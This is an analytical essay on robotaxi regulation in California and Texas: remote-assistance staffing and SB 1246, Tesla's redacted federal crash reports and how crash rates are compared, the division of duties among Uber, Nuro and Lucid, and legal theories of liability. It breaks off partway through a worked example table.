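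Both groups need a valid driving licence. Remote operators must have held theirs for three years and have no points for negligent driving. A company must remove anyone who stops meeting the requirements. The DMV has confirmed that it accepts foreign licences, so the rules allow Waymo to keep using its staff in the Philippines.

The California State Assembly paper also points out that California has set no limit on working hours for people who drive robotaxis remotely. Remote drivers of heavy lorries may drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour shift, and taxi drivers have a daily limit of 12 hours.

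Since July 1, 2026, each company has had to run a free telephone line for emergency officials whenever its driverless cars are on public roads. Someone who knows where the cars are and what they are doing must pick up within 30 seconds. Each car also needs a two-way voice link so that an official beside it can reach a person just as quickly. That person must be able to keep the car still, move it as the official directs or let the official move it.

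The line deals directly with the 53-minute hold, but answering a call is easier than moving a car. A company could assign five people to the telephones and meet the 30-second limit throughout a blackout while hundreds of cars waited for the rest of its staff. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 1246* (2026) reports that emergency crews had already told legislators that Waymo's earlier hotline kept them waiting and that remote assistants could not always fix the problem. In one incident, a driverless car stopped on a fire hose and cut off the water.

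### SB 1246

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1246, a bill by Senator Dave Cortese, on September 30, 2026. It takes effect on July 1, 2028. The final law is considerably milder than some of the drafts, so summaries of earlier versions are misleading. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), contains these main duties:

- **Local technicians.** A company must immediately send someone to a car that has crashed, become stuck or blocked traffic and needs help on the spot, or when an emergency official asks. The technician must have the authority and ability to drive or tow the car away.
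- **Fleet-wide failures.** A company must immediately tell the affected cities where its cars are and what state they are in, and send technicians to those that it can't recover remotely.
- **Remote capacity.** A company must have enough staff to respond immediately to every call for help, and enough network capacity for the largest number of simultaneous sessions that its own planning identifies. The staffing duty has an exception for mobile network failures outside its control.
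- **Remote drivers.** They must be in the United States and hold a licence that is valid for driving in California.
- **Records.** A company must report its response times to the DMV every quarter, and the DMV must publish a summary for each company.

In *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, Conklin (2026) argues on behalf of California's cities that companies have until now had no legal duty to send anyone to a stuck car. The police or fire crew at the scene had to deal with it.

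Cities and counties can sue companies that break the technician and notification rules, for up to $5,000 per violation. The maximum rises to $10,000 for each car that obstructs emergency work for more than 30 minutes after an official asks for a technician. If 50 cars did so in one night, the company could owe the city or county $500,000. A court can consider circumstances beyond the company's control. A company would surely cite a blackout, but it would be harder to argue that a staff shortage was beyond its control.

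The fines have a loophole because the 30 minutes start when an official requests a technician, and a dispatcher who is still on hold may not have requested one yet. A late answer breaks the separate 30-second rule, but SB 1246 sets no fine for that. A company that left calls unanswered would instead risk action against its permit, and the DMV cannot renew or expand a permit unless the company certifies that it complies.

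The DMV also has until July 2028 to set guidelines for how quickly a technician should arrive, reflecting traffic, location and the seriousness of the incident. An earlier version of the bill required technicians to reach the scene within 20 minutes at least 90% of the time. Some flexibility makes sense, because a technician can't reach a remote mountain road as fast as Market Street, but the law will do little if the guidelines are vague.

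### The dispute over fixed ratios

Earlier versions of SB 1246 would have required at least one remote assistant or driver for every three or five robotaxis, depending on the version. The Service Employees International Union (SEIU) sponsored the bill, and police chiefs, firefighters and the Teamsters supported it. Cortese argued that each remote operator was responsible for dozens of cars and that emergency crews had no time to wait for understaffed companies. Waymo's own figures support his claim about the number of cars per operator.

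The union also has an economic interest in the result. SEIU 1021's *SB 1246 advances, brings California one step closer* shows members of the California Gig Workers Union, which organises ride-hailing drivers, at a rally for the cause. A costly staffing rule would slow the spread of cars that compete with those drivers. This interest doesn't make the safety argument wrong, but it may help explain why the sponsors favoured a large fixed number of jobs over a limit on waiting times.

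Zoox, Nuro, Aurora and several trade groups opposed the bill. The Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, objected in *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* that a ratio treats remote drivers and remote assistants alike and is unrelated to how often cars request help.

The arithmetic mostly supports the opponents. At one person for every five cars, a fleet of 1,000 would need 200 people, exactly as many as in the blackout example. In an ordinary hour, on the earlier assumptions, about eight of them would be busy and the other 192 idle. If the next emergency produced 20 requests per car instead of 12, even 200 people would fall behind.

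Still, a ratio has the advantage that an inspector can check it by counting. The final law instead relies on each company to estimate the most remote sessions it might need at once, and a company that underestimates can meet the network requirement while remaining unprepared. The duty to respond to every call immediately is stricter, but a regulator may discover a breach only after the streets are blocked. The DMV could test for this in advance by having a company simulate a citywide blackout, with every car requesting help within the same ten minutes, and publish how long the cars waited.

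### The dispute over offshore staff

Markey's office objects to Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines because they do not hold US licences, their connection is slower, and foreign law may govern the data they see. The Star reported in February that Representative Carter had asked the Transportation Department to investigate on similar grounds. Markey's office says he plans a federal bill that would set standards for the location, qualifications and connection speed of remote staff.

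The concern about speed is the weakest of these. Waymo's connection to the Philippines is a tenth of a second slower than its connection within the United States. That delay could matter to a remote driver, but an assistant takes seconds to answer, and during the blackout a dispatcher waited 53 minutes. Even Markey's report says that no research has established how much delay makes remote assistance dangerous.

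The concern about licences is more reasonable, because rules about school buses and lane markings differ between countries, and passing an American driving test is at least some evidence that a person knows the American rules. Waymo responds that it trains and tests its staff on those rules. Both sides could cite the Austin case, in which the wrong answer came from Michigan. Working in the United States did not prevent that error, but one case is not enough to show whether staff there or abroad make more errors.

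SB 1246 requires remote drivers to work in the United States but allows remote assistants to work abroad. An earlier version would have required both groups to work in the United States and hold a California licence. The distinction makes sense as a way to limit delay, because only remote drivers depend on a fast connection. It is less convincing if the concern is knowledge of the road, since the assistant in Austin influenced the car's driving as much as a remote driver would have. Waymo could help resolve the question by publishing its American and Philippine centres' error rates on the same kinds of request.

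## Tesla in Texas: light permits and withheld crash accounts

California requires a company to log 100,000 test miles and convince the state that its cars pose no unreasonable risk before it can carry passengers in them without a driver. Texas requires it to file a form declaring that its cars meet the legal requirements. Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, before Texas required the form. For most of the service's first year, Tesla kept its description of every crash out of the public record.

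### Who gets the ticket

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2205*, a 2017 law, treated the owner of the automated driving system as the car's operator, whether or not that person was in the car, but "solely" for judging whether the car had obeyed traffic law. This rule was easier to apply when one company owned both the cars and the software, as Waymo does, than when a buyer owned the car and its maker kept the rights to the code.

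The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807*, passed in 2025, replaced that rule. The ADS is now the operator whenever it is driving, but police issue the citation to the car's owner or, if the car runs under a state authorization, to the company that holds it. A fleet operator with an authorization therefore gets the ticket even if another company wrote the software. In California, the notice of noncompliance would go to the maker of the driving system.

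The new rule also drops the word "solely". It makes the ADS the operator for purposes "including" traffic law, and the Act does not specify who pays damages after a crash. A company facing a lawsuit might argue that the ADS, not the company, was operating the car. The argument looks weak, because the same Act forbids a "person" to "operate" driverless cars commercially without an authorization, and that person is normally a company. An injured pedestrian could still claim that the company had run its fleet carelessly or sold a defective product.

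### What a company certifies

A company needs an authorization from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (Texas DMV) to carry passengers or goods commercially with no human driver. The company, or the maker of the car or its software, must state in writing that each car:

- can obey Texas traffic and vehicle law
- has a recording device
- has an ADS that complies with federal law, including vehicle safety standards
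- can reach a minimal risk condition if the ADS fails
- has a Texas registration and title
- carries the insurance that the law requires

The company must also certify that it has given the state police, the Texas Department of Public Safety (DPS), a plan for emergency crews. The plan explains how to reach the company's support staff, tell whether the car is driving itself, and tow it safely. The DPS web page *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists plans from 16 companies, including Tesla, Waymo and Zoox.

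The Texas DMV must approve any complete application. The authorization is free and never expires, though the company must report any important change within 30 days. According to the Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, the authorization requirement became enforceable on May 28, 2026, 90 days after the last of the state's rules took effect. Operating without an authorization is a criminal offence, and each day counts as a separate offence.

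Quartz (2026) reported the first figures from the state's registry that week: 577 cars for Waymo, 317 for Avride, 47 for Nuro, 42 for Tesla and 35 for Zoox. A company called Tesla Robotaxi, LLC holds Tesla's authorization, according to EVMagz.

### How Texas can stop a fleet

The Texas DMV can suspend an authorization immediately if a company fails to keep its documents up to date, but it cannot act that quickly against a dangerous car.

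To act on safety grounds, the department must find that a car is not in safe operational condition and that its driving has caused, or is likely to cause, serious bodily injury. Texas criminal law defines serious bodily injury roughly as an injury that risks death, disfigures someone permanently or causes a lasting loss of function. The department must then send the company its evidence and give it a reasonable time to make repairs. If the company fixes the problem and certifies how it did so, the case ends.

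If the company does not, the department can restrict, suspend or revoke the authorization. The company has ten days to ask for a review, and the department has ten days to decide it. The order takes effect only after that. The company can then demand a hearing, and it automatically gets its authorization back if the hearing does not take place within 60 days of the final decision.

The Texas DMV would have had difficulty dealing with Waymo's freeway failures under this procedure. Although nobody had been hurt, the department could have argued that a car entering a closed lane at freeway speed is likely to seriously injure a road worker. But it would have had to let Waymo correct the fault first. After the recall in June, Waymo could have certified in good faith that it had fixed the fault, and its cars would have kept entering closed lanes until the department issued a new notice and began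 the process again. California's order, by contrast, took effect the day after a Waymo tried to pass a police traffic break.

The high threshold also excludes most of what angered San Francisco. A stalled robotaxi that blocks a bus for an hour is unlikely to cause serious injury, and the Texas DMV says it will probably not act below that threshold. State law forbids Texas cities to regulate driverless cars, though police can still ticket the company for each violation.

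### A declaration or a review

The best argument for certification is that prior review can show less than it seems to. California's test-mile thresholds reveal little about serious crashes, and a state engineer reading a summary of a safety case knows much less about the software than its developers do. Certification also lets small companies start without months of paperwork.

But a review makes the company explain its evidence to someone who can refuse the permit. Texas asks the company only to state that the car is "capable" of obeying traffic law. That statement would be hard to prove false, because a car that runs a red light may still be capable of stopping at one.

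In Texas, Tesla certified its own robotaxis as Level 4. Its ride service in California uses Level 2 software with a human driver, and Tesla (2026) told California's utilities commission that such cars should stay outside the commission's autonomous vehicle programme. The Next Web (2026) asked whether the same cars could have different levels of capability in different places. They could, because a Level 4 system only has to drive itself within its operational design domain, and Tesla might have prepared its software for Austin but not for San Francisco. Texas accepted Tesla's statement without a reviewer asking for evidence that it had done so.

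### One company in every role

Tesla started with a safety monitor in each car and began removing the monitors on January 22, 2026, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of the company. By August, the Austin fleet appeared to be running without monitors, according to *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026). In early September, Tesla began carrying passengers there in the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel. NHTSA said it was evaluating the rollout, according to *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla’s Cybercab rollout* (Stanciuc, 2026).

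The registration of 42 cars in May gave the first official count of Tesla's Texas fleet, which had by then expanded to Dallas and Houston. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had predicted 500 in Austin alone by the end of 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo’s* (2026). The fleet has almost certainly grown since May. Tesla claimed about 380,000 driverless miles in late July, and Motorhead puts the total at nearly two million by the end of September. If both figures are right, 42 cars would have had to drive more than 500 miles each per day to cover the difference.

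Tesla builds the cars, writes the driving software and runs the service, so it has no supplier to blame for a crash. There is also no driver like McGee, who bore two-thirds of the fault in Miami. Tickets and permit orders go to the subsidiary that holds the authorization, but someone hurt in a crash could also sue the parent company as the maker of the car.

Tesla also holds nearly all the evidence, which is the drawback for outsiders. When one company makes the software and another runs the fleet, each has its own records and a reason to challenge the other's version of events.

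SB 2807 does little to open Tesla's records. It does not require companies to report each crash to the Texas DMV, and it gives the department no express power to demand video. Anyone in Texas who wants to compare robotaxi companies has to rely on the federal crash file.

### The federal crash reporting order

Since 2021, NHTSA has required crash reports under a standing general order. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), applies to companies that make cars with an ADS or Level 2 system, make those systems, or operate cars with an ADS. It defines an operator as the entity operating the car on a public road. Private owners do not have to report.

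A crash counts if the system was on at any time between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash. The company must report it even if its own car hit nothing, for example if the car allegedly braked in a way that made two other vehicles collide. The duty to report begins when the company hears of the crash from any source, including a news story it has not yet checked.

The company must report a crash within five days if someone was killed or taken to hospital, a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user was hit, or an air bag went off. For cars with an automated driving system (ADS), the same deadline applies if any vehicle had to be towed.

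Companies must report less serious ADS crashes monthly, by the 15th of the following month. The report must include any crash likely to have caused more than $1,000 in property damage. It must also include crashes with less damage if the company's car was the only vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or object. A robotaxi that scrapes a kerb can therefore appear in the report, but a minor crash in which another driver hits the robotaxi from behind may not.

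NHTSA made the order less demanding from June 16, 2025.

| | Before June 16, 2025 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment or a vulnerable road user | Report within one day, update within ten | Report within five days; the crash must have struck the road user |
| Tow-away | Within five days, for ADS and Level 2 | Within five days, for ADS only |
| Other ADS crashes | All of them, monthly | Monthly, above the damage threshold or if the car struck something or crashed alone |
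| Updates | Any important new information | Only for certain fields, such as injuries and the narrative |
| A month with no crashes | A report confirming this | Nothing |
| Several companies involved | A report from each | One report, unless another company has materially different information |

NHTSA no longer requires the one-day and ten-day reports over which Cruise was fined $1.5 million. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that the one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff available on weekends, while the agency often did not follow up for several days. NHTSA added that most companies contact it directly after a noteworthy crash. Cruise did so too, but did not mention the dragging. Still, the new five-day deadline gives a company time to find out what its own staff know, so it has less excuse for omitting the worst fact from its report.

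Accepting one report per crash saves paperwork, and NHTSA found that duplicates were of little use to its investigators. But if a software maker and a fleet operator agree on a single report, the agency may see only the version that suits them both.

A company that fails to report truthfully and on time risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations. The order lasts three years from April 24, 2025. It also needs clearance from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that approves federal demands for information. The previous three-year clearance dated from March 2023. In May 2026, NHTSA announced that it would keep the order unchanged and sought clearance for another three years. It is unclear whether the office has agreed, but companies have continued to report. The California State Assembly paper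 notes that if the federal order ended, California would still get crash reports in the same format under its own rules. SB 2807 includes no such backup for Texas.

### What a redacted report leaves out

A company may ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a crash report confidential: the version of the automated system, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the narrative, or written description of the crash. For the narrative, the company has to bracket the specific words it considers confidential and submit a justification. NHTSA asks for narrow claims and can reject them. Tesla had claimed confidentiality for the entire narrative of every robotaxi crash.

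In July 2025, one of Tesla's cars hit a metal fence in Austin while a remote driver was controlling it. The software had stopped the car and did not continue, so the safety monitor asked for help. The remote driver took over, steered left, mounted the kerb and hit the fence. The redacted entry for the crash still showed the city, the type of object, the speed of 8 miles an hour and a minor injury, but a reader would naturally have assumed that the software was driving. Tesla released the narratives of all 17 crashes it had reported by May 2026 in that month, and Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* summarises them.

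More information was public about the Santa Monica crash of January 2026, in which a Waymo struck a child (Fortune, 2026). Speed, injury and location data are public for both Tesla and Waymo, but Electrek found that Waymo and every other ADS operator except Tesla also published detailed crash narratives. An outsider could therefore read Waymo's account alongside the NTSB's findings. A company's account can be incomplete, as the Cruise case showed, but once it is public, a witness or a journalist can dispute it.

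The fence crash was one of several with a remote driver. *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators* (O'Kane, 2026) describes another from January 2026, in which a remote driver hit a construction barricade at about 9 miles an hour. Electrek (2026) reported a third, in Houston, which Tesla had marked in the form's field for remote driving. By November, Motorhead had counted five, including two that could be identified only from the narratives. Tesla had listed the ADS as engaged in all five. That may be correct under the 30-second rule, but anyone who reads only the public fields could mistake a person's error for the software's.

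### Tesla's case for secrecy

After *The Washington Post* sued for crash records from cars using Tesla's driver-assistance systems, Tesla argued in court that competitors could use the data to "assess the efficacy" of its hardware and software, which could cause it financial harm, The Drive reported. In April 2026, a federal judge largely agreed. The judge found that the version data and crash narratives qualified as confidential, but that NHTSA had not shown that releasing the design-domain data would do any harm, according to *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (Mealey's, 2026).

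This argument has some merit. A rival could learn from a long series of narratives which situations the software handles badly, and could use version numbers to track whether each update helped. But passengers and city officials need much the same information to judge how well the system works. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on SGO Extension* (2026) argues that redaction can hide critical details, and that narratives help safety researchers and the public understand how a crash happened.

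About a month after the ruling, Tesla released its robotaxi crash narratives anyway, for reasons O'Kane could not establish. They contained little that would help a competitor, and much of the detail was favorable to Tesla. In eight of the 17 crashes, another road user ran into the Tesla, usually while the Tesla was stopped. In another eight, the Tesla touched a stationary object such as a chain, a pole or a parked truck's bed, twice with a remote driver in control. The last crash involved a dog that ran into the road and survived.

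NHTSA could always read the unredacted crash narratives, so the redactions did not stop it from investigating. They did hide the narratives from passengers, researchers and Texas officials. This matters more in Texas than it would in California, because Texas lets companies start operating based on their own assurances and has to judge them by what happens afterwards.

### Why the crash rates do not compare

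Calculating a crash rate requires a count of crashes, the number of miles driven and a rule for which crashes to count. The federal file includes a crash count and has its own rule for which crashes to include, but companies do not have to report their miles. The published crash rates for Tesla depend heavily on the inputs people use.

| Source of the figure | What it counts | Miles | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
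| Fortune, February 2026 | 14 crashes reported to NHTSA, with monitors on board | About 800,000, estimated | One per 57,000 miles |
| Tesla, July 2026 | "Notable" driverless incidents | More than 380,000 | None |
| Motorhead's totals to September 2026 | 24 driverless crashes reported to NHTSA | Nearly 2 million | About one per 83,000 miles |
| Tesla, for human drivers | Minor collisions | Not given | One per 229,000 miles |

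Fortune (2026) compared the first figure with the last, which makes the robotaxis look about four times worse than people. But the federal count includes a car that touched a kerb at 2 miles an hour while parking, the kind of bump that people seldom report. The 800,000-mile estimate also covers only paid miles, while some of the crashes happened with no passenger in the car. If Tesla's cars drove many unpaid miles between trips, the true rate was lower. However, the monitors may have prevented some crashes, which would make the software look better than it was.

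Tesla's own claim, reported on July 22 in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026), has the opposite problem. Motorhead counted six reportable crashes involving Tesla's driverless cars in May and June alone. Both statements can be true because Tesla decides what counts as "notable."

The driverless cars have, surprisingly, a lower recorded crash rate than those with monitors, at one per 83,000 miles against one per 57,000, but there are too few crashes to establish a real difference. With 24 crashes in two million miles, the true driverless rate could be anywhere from about one per 56,000 miles to one per 130,000. Motorhead argues that the cars are getting worse, citing nine driverless crashes in August and six in September, up from three a month earlier in the summer. The increase could be due to worse driving or a bigger fleet, and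 distinguishing the two would require reliable monthly mileage. Mileage is also needed to interpret the Cybercab's eight crashes in roughly its first two months, which Loynds (2026) reported in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*.

Comparisons between companies and states have the same problem. According to the California State Assembly paper, the federal file contains 1,352 crashes in California and 237 in Texas since 2021, mainly because robotaxis have driven much more in California. NHTSA also warns that companies sometimes reported Level 2 systems as ADS, or ADS as Level 2, under earlier versions of the order.

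Counting only crashes that set off an air bag would give a fairer comparison with human drivers, because the count would not depend on whether someone chose to report a scrape. Such crashes are rare, though, so a small fleet would need to drive many more miles before its crash rate was reliable. NHTSA could start by requiring each company to report its monthly miles along with its crashes, with separate figures for freeways and city streets, and for driverless cars and cars with a human monitor.

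## Uber, Nuro and Lucid: one robotaxi, three companies

Uber plans to open a robotaxi service in the San Francisco Bay Area in early 2027. Three companies will split the jobs that Tesla does alone. Lucid, an electric carmaker, builds the cars. Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, supplies the ADS. Uber takes the bookings, and Uber or its partners will own the cars.

Maxwell reported that the companies began testing without safety drivers in November 2026 in Palo Alto, Mountain View, Los Altos and Sunnyvale. More than 100 of Lucid's Gravity SUVs are in the tests, according to Kothari's *Lucid Gravity Robotaxis Just Took A Major Step Toward Commercial Launch*. Lucid (2026) told investors that Uber and the fleet operators it chooses have committed to buy at least 35,000 cars over several years, provided that Lucid meets conditions on volume and quality.

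### Who does what

Lucid, Nuro, and Uber jointly announced in July 2025 that Uber or its fleet partners would own and operate the cars. Lucid fits the sensors and computers on its assembly line, and the cars receive Nuro's software when Uber puts them into service. Nuro leads the work on the safety case. Electrek reported in April 2026 that Uber and an outside partner will maintain the fleet, while Lucid does the warranty repairs.

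Nuro holds the testing permits. Its California DMV permit allows driverless testing in Santa Clara and San Mateo counties, day or night, at up to 45 miles an hour, according to Electrek. S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Nuro secures CPUC permit to advance robo-taxi testing in California* reports that Nuro also has a permit from the state's utilities commission to carry passengers with a safety driver. EVMagz noted that those approvals did not let Nuro charge fares or carry passengers without a safety driver, so the service needs more permits before it can open.

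| Job | Who does it | What is undecided or not public |
|---|---|---|
| Building the car | Lucid | The price Uber pays |
| Writing and updating the ADS | Nuro | The terms of Nuro's contract with Uber |
| Owning the cars | Uber or its fleet partners | How many cars each will own |
| Maintenance | Uber and a partner; Lucid under warranty | How Uber and the partner divide the work |
| Remote assistance | Nuro has its own staff; Uber offers the service to partners | Which company will do it after launch, and with how many people |
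| Bookings | Uber | |
| Insurance | Nuro must carry some under its agreement with Lucid | The amount, and what cover Uber will buy |
| Permits | Nuro, for testing | Which company will hold the permits for paid driverless trips |

Uber could take on more of these jobs. Its web page for self-driving companies, *Driving autonomous forward*, advertises remote assistance, a dashboard for monitoring a fleet, and a single insurance policy that covers carmakers, ADS makers, owners and fleet managers. A joint policy would help an injured pedestrian, because one insurer could pay the claim without first working out which company was at fault. Uber has not made clear whether this policy will cover the Lucid fleet.

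### What Uber and Lucid agreed

Lucid's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with the federal securities regulator, includes the company's contract with Uber. Lucid blacked out prices, deadlines and several whole clauses, but the rest shows how a carmaker can limit its responsibility for the driving software.

Lucid certifies that each car meets federal safety standards and obtains the permits needed for a human to drive it. Nuro alone must show that the car complies with the rules for autonomous driving. Nuro also sends software updates straight to the cars. Lucid does not test or install them and accepts no liability for their defects. The contract also requires Lucid to have a separate agreement under which Nuro covers Lucid's losses from claims arising from what the automated driving system does or fails to do.

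Some faults belong to neither the car nor the software alone. For example, the software might command full braking and the car might respond half a second late because each company's engineers assumed a different delay. Uber's fatal crash in 2018 involved a similar problem, because its software and the Volvo's own brakes could not work together. The contract classifies a fault as an "interoperability issue" if the ADS is not the only cause and the fault disappears when engineers remove the ADS from an otherwise sound car. The companies then look for the root cause and share responsibility for correcting it in proportion to how much each is to blame.

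However, only Uber and Lucid signed the contract. Each appoints two members to the committee that oversees the project, and the contract gives Nuro no seat. If Lucid blamed Nuro's code for the late braking, the outcome would depend on Nuro's agreements with Uber and Lucid, which do not appear to be public.

The contract also requires Uber to refer government inquiries about the cars to Lucid for a response. This makes sense for a faulty seat belt, but if a car dragged a pedestrian, as a Cruise car did in 2023, Lucid would be the least able of the three companies to explain the software's decision. Lucid and Uber may have meant the clause to cover only defects in the car itself, but its wording does not clearly exclude other questions.

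The contract makes "Uber and/or the ADS Provider" responsible for the permits that autonomous driving requires. This protects Lucid but leaves Uber and Nuro to decide which of them regulators will hold accountable.

### Waymo's cars on Uber's app

Uber's app already dispatches Waymo's cars in Austin and Atlanta. When Uber and Waymo announced the arrangement in September 2024, they said Uber would clean and repair the cars and run the depots. Waymo kept responsibility for the driving system, roadside assistance and part of the passenger support.

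Responsibility for a crash there is fairly easy to assign to Waymo, because it develops the software, supplies the cars and holds the driving logs. In Texas it also has the state authorization, so police send it the traffic tickets. Uber could still be negligent in its own work, for instance if its depot sent out a car with mud over a sensor.

Uber has a much larger role in the Bay Area service, because Uber or its partners will own the fleet and run it every day. Uber could not plausibly describe itself as just a booking app. But it will know less about how the cars drive than Waymo knows about its own, because Nuro writes the code.

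The arrangement with Waymo also shows why Uber wants a fleet of its own. Waymo plans to leave Uber's app and launch its own in both cities in January 2028, according to Maxwell. A platform has little power to demand logs or a contribution to crash costs from a company it relies on when that company can also sell rides directly.

### Nuro's duties after Uber buys the cars

Under California's deployment rules, Nuro is the "manufacturer", and Uber or a partner that buys the cars is only an "end user". Nuro's responsibility therefore continues after the sale. If Uber owned 5,000 cars and 200 of them missed an update that Nuro had validated, Nuro would have to keep those 200 from driving themselves, even if Uber had passengers waiting.

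Even with Nuro's proof that it can pay court judgments, the owner must still carry ordinary car insurance, so someone hurt in a crash would have at least two possible sources of compensation.

The division of work could cause trouble in an emergency. If a fire chief closed six streets, Nuro would have to direct the cars away, but Uber's app might keep assigning passengers inside the closed area. Nuro could refuse those trips only if the two companies had connected their systems and agreed in advance whose instructions take priority. Otherwise, the DMV could restrict Nuro's permit for a failure that was partly Uber's.

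### The gap in California's passenger rules

The California Public Utilities Commission designed its robotaxi permits for companies that run their own fleets, so in 2025 it had no specific rules for a partnership like Uber's. With Uber Black, Uber's premium service with human drivers, one licensed carrier passes trips to another. The commission thought a similar arrangement might suit robotaxis, but that it would first have to clarify the rules on data, accountability and safety.

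It put four questions to the companies and the public:

- Should the robotaxi operator's passenger safety plan cover the extra risks of taking trips from another company's platform?
- Should the plan include further emergency measures if passengers would contact the platform's customer support, including its complaints system, instead of the operator?
- Should the platform have to report the data that robotaxi operators report?
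- What else should the platform have to do before or during the service?

The questions about complaints and data are related. Suppose ten passengers tell Uber in one week that their car braked violently at the same junction. Uber's support staff might refund the fares and close the complaints without telling Nuro's engineers, who could spot a fault. If only Nuro reported to the commission, the commission would not hear of the complaints either. Requiring Uber to forward safety complaints to Nuro and the commission within a day would be a small burden.

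The commission's existing rules also allow a carrier to use only vehicles that it owns or leases, as Baker's *Track 1A Decision* (2026) explains. The commission has made exceptions for cars that belong to the carrier's parent company, but Uber is only an investor in Nuro. To be the carrier, Nuro would have to lease the cars from Uber or obtain a new exemption. A lease would probably satisfy the rule, but it would be a strange solution, since Nuro would become the official carrier for a fleet that Uber still ran. If Uber were the carrier instead, it would need a DMV deployment permit, which only an ADS maker can get.

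Commissioner Matthew Baker proposed the Track 1A decision on September 4, 2026. It covers exemptions, permit reinstatement, changes to a car's operational design domain, airports, and vehicles built without driver controls. Baker would let staff approve certain familiar exemptions, which would last as long as the carrier kept its authorization and the facts did not materially change. Waymo, Zoox and Volkswagen had all asked for exemptions that did not need annual renewal.

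The proposal has no legal effect unless the commission votes to adopt it, which could happen as early as October 8. Even if adopted, it would not resolve the four partnership questions. The only issue it leaves for another decision in the same track is whether children may ride alone, so rules for partnerships will have to come later in the proceeding, and Uber's planned launch could easily come before them.

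### Privately owned robotaxis

The commission also asked what should happen if people let their own self-driving cars earn fares on a ride-hailing platform. In its order, it cited Tesla's plans for its "Robotaxi" service as an example of how private cars might join a platform. In 2025, nobody in California could buy a Level 4 or Level 5 car for personal use. Mercedes-Benz had sold a small number of Level 3 cars, which still need a driver.

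For Level 3 cars, the California Public Utilities Commission asked what training drivers should have, whether to limit their hours to prevent fatigue, and whether they should get the passenger's consent before the car takes over. For cars that need no driver, it asked whether to create a new kind of permit. It also asked whether trips should fall under the reporting rules for robotaxis, the rules for ride-hailing platforms, or both, and whether private cars would need extra inspections of their sensors and software.

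A private owner would be a poor accountable principal. Someone who owns one car might neglect to clean its cameras or ignore a brake warning, and should answer for that. But the ADS maker controls how the car drives, and the platform decides which trips it takes. The owner would also see only one car's history. Making the owner answer for everything would put the loss on the person with the least money and the least ability to prevent it. The platform could take on the duties of a fleet operator instead, such as keeping its cars away from emergencies and answering calls from the police.

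### Which company should pay: four legal theories

Legal scholars disagree about who should pay when a self-driving car hits someone. Most of their proposals predate services like Uber's, so the word "manufacturer" in them can be ambiguous when Lucid makes the car and Nuro makes the self-driving system.

*Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* (Abraham and Rabin, 2019) proposes a scheme called "manufacturer enterprise responsibility". Makers of highly automated vehicles would pay into a fund that compensates people injured by them, and victims would not have to prove negligence or a defect. The scheme would replace ordinary lawsuits for these injuries once such vehicles made up a quarter of all registered vehicles. Its main attraction is that victims could get their hospital bills paid without months of expert evidence about an algorithm. Its weakness, when different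 companies build and operate the cars, is that the makers would also pay for harm caused by the operator's decisions, such as sending cars out in thick fog, unless the fund charged operators for it.

Mark Geistfeld defends a version of existing product liability law in *A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017). He would hold the maker strictly liable if the system malfunctioned, for example because of a bug. If the system worked as designed and the car still crashed, the maker could defend itself by showing that it had tested the system enough and warned buyers of the remaining risk. Geistfeld suggests that the tests should show that the cars are at least twice as safe as ordinary ones. This gives makers a clear target and rewards them for reducing crashes overall. But a pedestrian never agreed to the remaining risk and doesn't benefit from a warning to the buyer.

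In *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023), William Widen and Philip Koopman instead propose judging how the software drove in the particular crash. They argue that a "computer driver" should owe the same duty of care as a competent human driver, and that the manufacturer should be liable if the software breaches that duty. A victim could then bring an ordinary negligence claim without having to find the fault in the code. The law would treat the software as a driver only to decide whether it drove carelessly.

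The difference matters most for a fleet with a good average record and one repeated failure. Suppose a robotaxi entered a closed freeway lane and hit a road worker. Under Geistfeld's approach, the maker might argue that the system worked as designed and that its cars were far safer than human drivers overall. Widen and Koopman's approach would require the maker to explain why a careful driver would have gone past the cones. Their approach seems fairer to the road worker, because a human driver with a clean record still has to pay damages for a careless crash.

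Other proposals put the liability on owners or operators. Sophia Duffy and Jamie Hopkins, in *Sit, Stay, Drive* (2013), compare self-driving cars to dogs and would make owners strictly liable for the damage their cars do. In *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019), a European Commission expert group distinguished a "frontend operator", who decides on the use of a technology and benefits from it, from a "backend operator", who supports it and keeps defining how it works. The group would put strict liability on whichever has more control over the risk.

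Uber resembles the frontend operator and Nuro the backend operator. Nuro has more control over whether a car detects a cyclist, and Uber has more control over whether it drives past a stadium as the crowd is leaving. The expert group's test is sensible when one company clearly controls more of the risk, but after a crash Uber and Nuro could argue for years over which of them did.

### A worked example

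Suppose a fleet's expected harm over a year is $900,000, counting each possible crash at its cost multiplied by its chance of happening. The ADS maker could spend $400,000 on software improvements that would avert $500,000 of this harm. The operator could spend $50,000 on routing cars away from dangerous junctions, which would avert another $300,000. Assume the two measures prevent different crashes, and each company spends money on safety only if that saves it more than it spends.

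| Who is liable | What they do | Spent on safety | Remaining harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Nothing | $0 | $900,000 | $900,000 |
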